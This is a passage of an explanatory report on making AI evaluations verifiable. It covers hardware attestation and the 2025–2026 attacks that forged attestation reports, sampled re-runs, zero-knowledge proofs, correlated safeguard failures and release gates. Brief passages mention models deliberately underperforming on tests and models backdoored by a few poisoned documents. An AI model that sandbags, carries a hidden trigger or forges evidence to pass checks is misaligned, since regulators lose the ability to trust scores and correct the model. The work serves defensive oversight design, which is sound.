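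Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies the method to public agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. For Birch's test it would work like this:

1. **Measurement.** As the environment starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it loads. If the software is the word BOOT, the toy digest is 57.
2. **Challenge.** The regulator sends a new random number, 5814.
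3. **Test.** The software loads Alder's model and Birch's questions, computes their digests (74 and 90), asks the questions and arrives at a score of 92.
4. **Signed report.** The processor signs "software 57, model 74, test 90, challenge 5814, score 92".
5. **Appraisal.** The regulator checks that the signing key has a certificate from the processor's maker, that 57, 74 and 90 are the digests it expects, and that 5814 is the number it sent.

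If Alder rewrites the software to add 31 points to every score, the software changes from BOOT to, say, BOAT, which has the digest 15. The processor will put 15 in its report, and Alder cannot change this to 57 because the software has no access to the signing key.

The processor attests only to the digest, 57. The software with that digest supplies everything else, so somebody has to read its source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the same digest. Outsiders sometimes cannot do this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at a company that builds on such hardware, points out that Google signs and publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source code. A customer can confirm that the firmware is the file Google intended but cannot easily tell what it does.

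The measurement also does not cover anything the processor does not hash. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which a malicious host inserted code into a protected virtual machine through configuration tables that the launch measurement left out.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the regulator needs a second attestation report, from the GPU. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, combines Intel's TDX with Nvidia's H100. Its protected virtual machine treats the GPU as untrusted until it obtains the GPU's own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same arrangement on newer chips, with encrypted links between the main processor and the GPUs and between the GPUs themselves. The regulator therefore has to trust two chipmakers. *Blueprint,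 Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Attestable Audits

Alder does not want to give Birch its weights, and Birch does not want to show Alder its questions, because Alder could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit that keeps both secret. It has three stages:

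1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit machine, a protected environment makes a smaller, quantised copy. It then publishes an attestation that links the copy's digest to the original's.
2. **Audit.** A new environment proves to Alder and Birch which software it is running. Alder uploads its encrypted weights, and Birch uploads its encrypted questions and test code. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases only one overall score. An attestation ties the score to the digests of the model, code and questions, and goes into a transparency log.
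3. **Use.** A customer sends an encrypted question to an environment that has checked the model's digest against the log. The answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

The third stage closes a gap in Birch's signed report. If the cloud host swaps the weights after the audit, the environment will not start. A customer who receives a dangerous answer can also take it to the regulator with proof that the audited model produced it.

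The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected computing environments. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, quantised to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they also ran the same quantised model without an enclave and a higher-precision version on a GPU.

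| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, more precise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's overhead relative to the GPU as 21.7 times, but this is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave (2.61 ÷ 0.12). The enclave's own figures give about 48 times. Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished version on protected GPUs could reduce it to about five times.

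The preparation stage lets Alder sell the full model on the strength of an audit of the smaller one, and the attestation proves only that Alder made one from the other. Here the two versions differed in accuracy by 7.5 points, partly because of the lower precision. A regulator that sets a pass mark should therefore require a test of the version in use.

Everyone also has to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep out an attacker with physical access to the machine, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide, and offers no defence against an Amazon insider with such access. One advantage for a regulator is that only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation, so a valid one shows that the test ran on Amazon's premises and not on Alder's.

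### The forged reports of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected environments. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that they built the device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted the key that signs SGX attestations. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needed a device costing less than 50 euros and limited access to the server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven. It worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reported that the attack falsified AMD's attestation.

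Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, the current type. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.

| Attack | Processors | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | Physical access; under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Forged SGX reports |
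| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Physical access; under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel; falsified reports on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports; a signing key taken from a protected virtual machine on AMD |

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, estimates that TEE.fail takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates about 15. An attack of either length would fit into a maintenance visit.

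The researchers forged one TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. With such a key, Alder could forge a report stating "software 57, model 74, test 90, challenge 5814, score 92" without running anything, and it would pass every check in the regulator's appraisal.

The attack also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, even though the researchers did not extract a key from a GPU. A GPU's report shows that a genuine, correctly configured GPU exists somewhere, and the main processor's report is supposed to show that the GPU belongs to the machine being checked. Once the researchers could forge the main processor's report, they presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running a language model interface with no protection.

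### What the makers replied

Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand such physical attacks, and declined to list them as a vulnerability. It said that an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that the company planned no mitigations because it, too, considers physical attacks out of scope.

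Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable because of how they encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, a compromise that let Intel raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption method with an update.

Treating physical attacks as out of scope is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company and worries about hackers, since guards and cameras keep hackers away from the memory slots. It does not help a regulator when the party under examination has the machine. If Birch's test runs in Alder's own data centre, Alder has full physical access to the machine.

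Rezabek (2025) points out in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation reports certify what code is running but not whether the machine is in a trusted data centre, which lets an attacker combine valid attestations from different machines. His remedy, which he tested on Google Cloud, ties the report to evidence from a second security chip in the same chassis. Intel has published another remedy, in which a data centre operator signs the identity number of each processor it controls. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, Intel had not released the tools for its version and AMD had announced nothing similar.

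A regulator can manage without either by keeping a list of processors in data centres that it has inspected and that Alder does not run, and rejecting reports from all others. The blockchain networks that publicly responded to the 2025 attacks either already controlled who could run their machines or began to do so.

### Forgery without touching the machine

Physical security would not have stopped two attacks from 2026, both on AMD processors. *Fabricked* (2026) describes how a malicious cloud host can forge SEV-SNP attestation reports using only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reported that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the attack in April and that it succeeded every time. AMD accepted this one as a vulnerability, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released or planned fixes for some Zen 5 processors.

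The other attack defeated a safeguard meant to stop anyone from using a flaw in old firmware to forge a report from new firmware. AMD's processors derive the attestation key by repeatedly hashing a secret stored in the chip, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. If version 5 receives the secret after 250 hashes and version 4 after 251, an attacker who breaks into version 4 would have to reverse a hash to get version 5's key.

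Shen and Qin extracted the original secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's third generation of server processors, using only software. Anyone with the secret can compute the key for every firmware version and forge reports for all of them.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step of this attack as a legacy problem that the company mitigated in 2021. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the second step, since it depends on the first. That answer is weak because a host who controls the machine can put the old firmware back, and AMD introduced the chain of keys to make such rollbacks harmless. The regulator should not accept a report from a Milan processor unless it trusts everyone who has controlled the machine since it was new, because a secret extracted two years ago still works today.

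AMD sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access. A regulator that relies on attestation should therefore ask for both the processor model and the firmware version, and keep its own list of the combinations it accepts.

### Rebuilding the software and re-running a sample

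The regulator, or somebody it trusts, repeats the computation on its own machine and compares the results. This method does not require trusting a chip inside Alder's building.

A software build is the easiest computation to repeat. If the source code, compiler and settings are public, anyone can rebuild the program and compare digests. If the digests differ, the published program is not the one the source describes. Liu and Tsai's study of quantised models showed how often a missing setting prevents this check.

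Repeating an entire evaluation takes as much computation as the original, so the regulator might re-run only a sample. Suppose Birch's test has 1,000 questions. Birch puts all the answers and marks into a Merkle tree and sends the regulator the root. The regulator draws 50 question numbers at random only after receiving the root, because if Birch knew the sample in advance, it could do those 50 honestly and invent the rest. Birch then supplies those 50 entries with their inclusion proofs, and the regulator asks Alder's model the same questions.

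If one of the 1,000 results is false, the chance that the sample includes it is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 percent. If 20 are false, the regulator misses them only when all 50 draws come from the 980 honest results. The chance of that is

(980 ÷ 1,000) × (979 ÷ 999) × … × (931 ÷ 951) ≈ 0.355,

so the regulator catches at least one false result 64.5 percent of the time.

| False results in 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
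|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 20 | 64.5% | 138 |
| 310 | Over 99.99% | 9 |

The last row is Birch's case. Raising a score from 61 to 92 on a test of 1,000 questions takes 310 false results, and nine checks would probably expose the fraud. Sampling therefore works well against a grossly inflated average, but badly when a single segment matters. If the 1,000 segments were stages of Alder's training, and Alder had taught the model a hidden behaviour in one of them, the regulator would have only a 5 percent chance of checking that stage.

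### When honest runs disagree

The same AI computation can give slightly different results each time it runs, which makes it harder to decide when a stated result is false. Computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processing units, and the order can change with the chip, the software or the number of users sharing the machine. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a tiny difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer.

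Many models also generate text partly at random. In the Attestable Audits prototype, the same quantised model scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent on the general-knowledge benchmark in three set-ups, and the researchers attribute the differences to this randomness. With 500 questions and a score near half, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. So if Birch reports 52.6 percent and the regulator gets 48.6, both could be reporting honestly.

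Fixing the chip type, the software and the starting value of the random number generator removes much of the variation. The regulator can also feed Birch's recorded answer back into the model and check, at each token, whether the model would have been likely to choose it. One unusual token then doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This is faster than generating a new answer, because the model can process all the recorded tokens together.

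Some tolerance remains, and a cheat can use it. If the regulator accepts a difference of 2 points, Birch can safely add 2 points.

### Proof-of-learning and its failure

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a similar but short-lived idea for training. A developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and accepts the record if the result is close enough. The researchers argued that faking such a record for a stolen model would take as much computation as training the model honestly.

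In 2022, Zhang and colleagues produced false records that passed the check and took less computation than training. In 2023, Fang and colleagues produced forgeries that took even less computation and worked across different verifier settings. They concluded that a provably secure version of the check would require a better understanding of how training works. Part of the problem was that the verifier had to allow for rounding errors in honest records, which left room for a forger to construct intermediate copies that were never part of any training run.

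The episode does not discredit re-running in general. A forger of training records could choose the intermediate copies to suit the check, but Birch has much less to choose in an evaluation, where the model, the questions and the marking rule are fixed in advance.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show a regulator that a committed model scores 92 on a given test, without revealing the model's weights or requiring a trusted chip.

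Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much quicker than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying grids of numbers. Take a small example, with semicolons between the rows:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

Suppose Alder claims that the last number is 51. The regulator picks a random column, say (1, 3), and multiplies it by the second grid, which gives (23, 31). Multiplying that by the first grid gives (85, 193). Then the regulator multiplies (1, 3) by Alder's claimed answer and gets (85, 196). The results differ, so the claim is false. With the correct 50, both would be (85, 193).

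The check saves no work on grids this small. For two grids with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 10¹² steps and the check takes about 3 × 10⁸, more than 3,000 times fewer. A false answer passes only if the error cancels out when multiplied by the random column, and choosing the column's entries from a large range of numbers makes that very unlikely.

In this example the regulator sees all the numbers. In a zero-knowledge proof, Alder first publishes a commitment to its weights, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves that hidden numbers matching the commitment pass similar checks at every layer of the model, for every question, and that the marks add up to 92. A hash function can supply the random choices, so Alder produces the proof alone and anyone can verify it later.

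The computational burden falls on whoever makes the proof. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A GPU runs the pass itself in about a second or less. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 questions would take one machine more than ten days. Leading models are far larger and often write thousands of tokens before they answer. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

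For a small model, such as a classifier that screens job applications, generating a proof may already be practical. But proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the proof may describe a rounded version of the model. The regulator again has to ask whether that is the version in use, and also has to trust the program that checks the proof. Many systems with very short proofs rely on elliptic curves, and a serious break in those would let a forger prove a false score. Systems built only on hash functions avoid this risk but have larger proofs.

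| Method | Whom or what the regulator must trust | Cost | What a cheat can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip makers, whoever holds the machine, and the reviewed software | About 48 times GPU cost in the 2025 prototype; perhaps 5 times with protected GPUs | Extracting a key and signing false reports |
| Re-running a sample | The regulator's own machine and its random draw | 5 percent of the original work for 50 questions in 1,000, plus access to the weights | Falsifying a few results, or staying within the tolerance |
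| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking program | Up to 15 minutes for each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model | Proving the score of a different version |

The methods can also support one another. If Alder refuses to hand over its weights for a re-run, the regulator can repeat the sample in a protected environment at a data centre it has inspected. Alder could then forge the result only by breaking into that data centre, which belongs to someone else.

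### Two rival states

Suppose two rival states promise not to deploy any powerful model until it has passed an agreed test. Each wants proof that the other has complied, but neither will show the other its model's weights.

Hardware attestation is difficult here because the states have no chip maker that both trust. If the chips come from a company in the first state, the second will suspect that the first can order the company to hand over keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every processor they ship, and that a secret US legal demand could reach it. The author admits that this is speculation, but a rival's intelligence service would plan for it anyway. The host is also a government with its own laboratories, and it could afford attacks that cost far more than a $1,000 interposer.

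Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. One sound machine is enough to expose a false score, but the weights can leak if any one machine is compromised. A state that added its rival's chips to the test would therefore gain credibility but risk leaking its model's weights.

The states could instead re-run samples on a computer that both have inspected. They might buy ordinary chips at random on the open market, so that neither has to trust the other's factory, keep the machine in a sealed room with no outside connection, and destroy its memory afterwards. Both would have to let model weights into the room and agree beforehand how large a difference between runs counts as cheating.

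Zero-knowledge proofs are in principle the best option for rivals, because they don't require a shared machine or reveal the model's weights. But they take too much computation to use on the models that an agreement between rivals would cover.

Researchers disagree on how far this puts verification out of reach. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, surveyed methods for verifying agreements between states in 2024 and found that many of the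 less intrusive ones still needed research. A 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require large investments in new equipment.

These conclusions are compatible because Ansari asks whether a mechanism holds up against a hostile state that runs the machines, while the Oxford report considers states that have agreed to build verification equipment and admit inspectors. Their agreement can replace some missing technology, but neither it nor any proof about the declared machines can reveal a data centre that a state never declared. The states would still need to count chips and track where they went.

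### Poor tests and unreported runs

Even a perfect proof that the score was 92 does not show that the score matters. Bicakci notes that when a model assesses grant applications, attestation can show that the declared model and marking scheme processed the unaltered application, but not that the model made a good decision. Likewise, an attested score is of little use if Birch chose a test that is too easy. Some models can also deliberately underperform in tests, a risk that Schnabl and colleagues mention. If a model did this in a test of dangerous abilities, its attested score would be accurately recorded but misleadingly low.

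A proof of one run also doesn't reveal the others, so Alder can still choose which results to show, each with a genuine attestation. The design by Schnabl and colleagues records each audit's result in a public log, but its threat model excludes attacks that block communication, so whoever controls the network could stop a bad result from reaching the log.

Besides making Alder register its runs in advance, the regulator can send a separate challenge number for each permitted attempt and accept only results that contain one of these numbers. Alder can still rehearse on its own machines with similar questions and apply for the official test only when it expects to pass.

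## How several safeguards combine, and when they fail together

Every safeguard described so far lets some falsifications through. Security engineers therefore use defence in depth, which means combining several safeguards so that a falsified record is still stopped if one of them fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, recommends this approach and compares it with disease prevention. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they reduce infections substantially.

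The argument for defence in depth has three premises:

1. Each safeguard catches some falsifications.
2. The safeguards fail largely independently, so getting past one doesn't make it easier to get past the others.
3. When a safeguard raises an alarm, somebody acts on it.

If all three conditions hold, a few mediocre safeguards can be very effective together. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 5 percent of falsifications. All three will miss the same falsification only 0.0125 percent of the time (0.05³), or once in 8,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of them add nothing.

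### Which safeguards catch which falsifications

Multiplying the miss rates in this way makes sense only if every safeguard has some chance of catching the falsification. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, shows this with invented detection rates for an insurance company's chatbot. When users try to persuade the chatbot to break its rules, the model refuses 60 percent of attempts, a filter on questions stops 70 percent, and a filter on answers stops 50 percent. The share that succeeds is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 percent. But all three let through every request for a document the user has no right to see, and only an access check on the document stops those requests.

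The Alder case has the same pattern. The table below applies if Birch and the cloud host put their signed records in a witnessed log, Alder must register each evaluation before starting it, and the regulator can re-run tests or demand hardware attestation.

| Falsification | Signatures and digests | Witnessed log | Repeated or attested computation | Inspectors and insiders | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
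| Alder changes Birch's FAIL to PASS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone asks Birch | Officials who skip the checks |
| A thief signs with Birch's key | No | Yes, if Birch watches the log | Yes | Yes, if someone asks Birch | Decisions made before anyone notices |
| Birch signs a false score | No | No | Yes | Perhaps | Small exaggerations |
| Alder sells weights that Birch never tested | Yes, if someone checks the files in use | No | Yes, if the running system attests to its weights | Yes | A swap between checks |
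| The host switches off the filter | No | No | Yes, if the attestation covers the filter | Perhaps | Filters outside the measured software |
| Alder hides three failed evaluations | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | Tests that Alder never registers |
| The host deletes the COPY entry | No | Yes, if witnesses had cosigned it | No | Perhaps | Deletion before the witnesses sign |
| An administrator copies the weights and logs nothing | No | No | No | Perhaps | Most of the risk |
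| Birch uses a test that is too easy | No | No | No | Perhaps | Disagreement about what to test |

The regulator has several chances to catch an edited report, but only one technical safeguard against a false score, which is re-running the test. If re-running the test misses 5 percent of false scores, those get past the technical checks however many signatures and witnesses the report has. None of the technical safeguards in the table catches unlogged copying or an easy test.

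A developer that wants to cheat can choose the falsification with the fewest safeguards against it. The comparison with disease prevention doesn't hold here, because an infection can't deliberately target people's weakest precaution. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that methods like defence in depth are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents.

### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

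Nuclear engineers have studied simultaneous failures for decades, because a power plant with three backup pumps is still unprotected if one fault can stop them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes".

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple way to calculate their effect, called the beta factor model. Let p be the chance that one safeguard fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the safeguards. The shared cause then defeats every safeguard with probability βp, and each safeguard fails separately with probability (1 − β)p. For three safeguards, the chance that all fail is approximately

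βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

If p is 5 percent and a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause, this gives 0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051. The safeguards together miss about 0.51 percent of falsifications. That is about forty times as many as they would miss if they were independent.

| Arrangement (each safeguard misses 5 percent) | Falsifications that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.0125% |
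| Three safeguards, a tenth of misses shared | 0.51% |
| Four safeguards, a tenth of misses shared | 0.50% |
| Three safeguards, a twentieth of misses shared | 0.26% |
| Any number, all misses shared | 5% |

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness barely reduces the chance that all of them fail, whereas halving the shared weakness nearly halves that chance. In Dung and Mai's example, if one tenth of each safeguard's failures came from a shared cause (β = 0.1), the chance that all ten safeguards fail would rise from one in 10 billion to about one in 100.

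The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always defeats every safeguard. The NRC says that nuclear plants typically use more detailed models, in which a common cause can disable only some components, but that the beta factor can still help when information is scarce. Information is very scarce in AI governance, and nobody knows the real value of β there, so one tenth is only an illustration.

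*Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) derives a similar limit for systems that protect a secret key with two methods. If c is the chance of a shared failure, and a and b are the chances that each method fails separately, both fail with probability c + (1 − c)ab. This total cannot fall below c, however good the two methods become. When c is at least as large as a, adding the second method can at best halve the risk. For example, if Birch's signing system has a 1 percent chance of failing by itself and a 1 percent chance of failing because of its login provider, a second system with the same provider can reduce the total only from about 2 percent to 1 percent.

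### Falsifications that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can also fail together even when they share no components, because some falsifications are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose that 10 percent of falsifications are skilful, and that each safeguard misses half of these but catches all the clumsy ones. Each safeguard still misses 5 percent overall, but three of them together miss 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, of the skilful ones. That is 1.25 percent of all falsifications, a hundred times the figure for independent safeguards. A forger who makes only skilful falsifications would succeed 12.5 percent of the time.

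*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a formula for this effect in software development, where one AI model may write a program and another check it. For two safeguards, the chance that both miss a falsification is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how far their misses coincide. In the example, 2.5 percent of falsifications get past both safeguards. The product of the average miss rates is 0.25 percent, and the covariance accounts for the other 2.25 percentage points. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

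A regulator could measure how often safeguards fail together by adapting Ghanem's method, which uses planted flaws. It might run 200 falsified reports through two safeguards and find that each misses ten. If the safeguards failed independently, both would miss an average of 0.5 reports. If both miss the same four, joint failures are eight times as common as independence predicts.

### Common causes in AI governance

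A shared login provider can make several safeguards fail together. Suppose Birch and Alder both sign through Sigstore with accounts at the same provider, and the operators of two of the witnesses also use that provider to log in to their servers. Someone who controls the provider could sign as Birch and Alder and make both witnesses cosign a false history. The regulator would see evidence that seemed to come from four separate organisations when one intruder controlled all of it.

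Relying on one chip maker has the same effect. The attestations of Birch's test and of the model now in use may both depend on the same maker's keys, so a flaw in its processors would undermine both. Adding a second maker does not necessarily solve the problem. In the TEE.fail attack, forged reports from the main processor were enough to defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation too.

Money can also be a common cause of failure. If Alder pays Birch to run tests, a second evaluator to repeat them, and a consultant to inspect the host, all three have a reason to please Alder, even if their methods are completely different, because they risk losing it as a client.

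A shared signature algorithm is easier to overlook. Birch's signature, the timestamp, the log's checkpoint and the witnesses' cosignatures may all use elliptic curves. If the undisclosed findings of December 2026 turn out to break those curves, an attacker could forge all four.

Evaluators may also rely on the same AI model. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions, still use the same model, and be misled by it in the same way. If Birch and a second evaluator both use that model to mark answers, they may both pass the same dangerous reply. Ghanem cites a study that found models' errors become more alike as the models improve, but acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured the effect across building, defending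 and testing software.

Buying from different suppliers helps only if the products really differ. The NRC describes a 1998 incident at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The plant used two kinds of drive so that one fault would not stop all the pumps, but both kinds of pump had packing that could fail. The NRC tells its analysts not to lower their estimate of common-cause failures just because the other components passed a test after the first one broke. Likewise, if a thief obtains Birch's key through its login provider, the fact that other evaluators have noticed nothing is weak evidence that their accounts are safe.

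### Whether anyone acts on an alarm

Safeguards prevent harm only if officials act on the alarms. Suppose the three safeguards together miss 0.51 percent of falsifications and officials act on 90 percent of the alarms. The share of falsifications that succeeds is then 1 − 0.9949 × 0.9, or 10.5 percent. Making the safeguards fully independent would reduce this only to 10.0 percent, so the regulator would gain far more by following up the alarms it already receives. TanStack's build service recorded both malicious releases as failed runs, but the packages still reached users.

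Officials often ignore alarms because so many are false. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 reports are falsified, and that each of three safeguards independently flags 2 percent of the honest ones. At least one safeguard will then flag 5.9 percent of honest reports (1 − 0.98³), or about 58. Even if the safeguards catch all 10 falsified reports, only about one alarm in seven is real. Similarly, in the simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, two filters together blocked 4.9 percent of legitimate requests.

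The regulator can reduce the problem by handling each kind of alarm differently. A mismatched digest means the file is not the one Birch tested, though the reason may be innocent. A re-run that scores two points lower may be due to chance, so the regulator should first repeat it with more questions. For the most reliable alarms, the regulator can also suspend approval automatically until somebody investigates.

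### A release gate

A release gate is software that refuses a model unless the evidence about it satisfies a written policy. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose one in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* for organisations that download models, datasets and software from outside. Their "attestation-aware promotion gate" decides whether to promote an artifact into a trusted environment, where the organisation trains or runs its models.

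Each artifact should arrive with signed claims tied to its digest. Training claims cover the data, code, settings and hardware behind it. Release claims cover its file format, any code inside it, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions it needs. The gate then works through these steps:

1. It checks the format and refuses unsafe ways of loading the file.
2. It verifies any signatures and provenance.
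3. It scans the files for malicious code.
4. If the organisation has tools that watch software as it runs, the gate can take their findings into account.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and records why.

In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site. Its file format can run code as the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team may then load it in an isolated environment, and if the model's code tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

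Tan and colleagues have not reported any test results, but they plan to test the gate against impostor packages, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with hidden backdoors. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100 percent on this measure, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless artifacts matters just as much.

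Backdoors will be the hardest threat for the gate to stop. These are behaviours trained into a model that appear only in response to a trigger, and a backdoored model can arrive with accurate claims and valid signatures. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. They recommend combining secure infrastructure, audits of training data, tests of the model itself and monitoring in use, but judge all four "significantly underdeveloped".

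Salfeld-Nebgen's design, which controls the actions of AI agents, refuses by default. Its sample policy releases new software only if the tests pass and cover at least 80 percent of the code, two people have approved it, no review comments are unresolved, and a scan finds no serious vulnerabilities. The regulator could write a similar policy for Alder, which would allow the model only if:

- the files match the root digest in a statement that Alder signed;
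- an accredited evaluator's report names that digest, the current test version and the filter setting;
- the tests ended within the last six months;
- every registered evaluation of those weights has a published result, and none is a fail;
- enough independent witnesses have cosigned the log.

Alder's extra day of training would change the digest, so the gate would stop the new weights until somebody tested them.

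A gate makes people apply the policy consistently, even if the policy is bad. It can also become a common cause of failure, because every safeguard's result passes through it. An intruder who can edit the policy doesn't need to defeat the signatures, the log or the re-run. The regulator should therefore require two people to approve any policy change and put each version's digest in a witnessed log.

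Exceptions are another weak point. Suppose the gate normally requires hardware attestation but accepts a signature alone when the attestation service is down. An attacker with a stolen signing key can then pass the gate by taking the service offline. Alotaibi and colleagues proved a similar result for key protection. A system that falls back on one method whenever the other is unavailable is no more secure than the fallback alone.

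### Independent auditors, surprise inspections and whistleblowers

Many of the gaps in the Alder table can be closed only by people. An evaluator that doesn't depend on Alder for income has less reason to choose an easy test. The regulator could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these auditors regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. AI developers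 who choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest, although a model's safety is harder to judge than a factory's emissions.

California considered requiring outside audits of AI developers. One draft delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law, SB 53 of 2025, omitted the audit requirement in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

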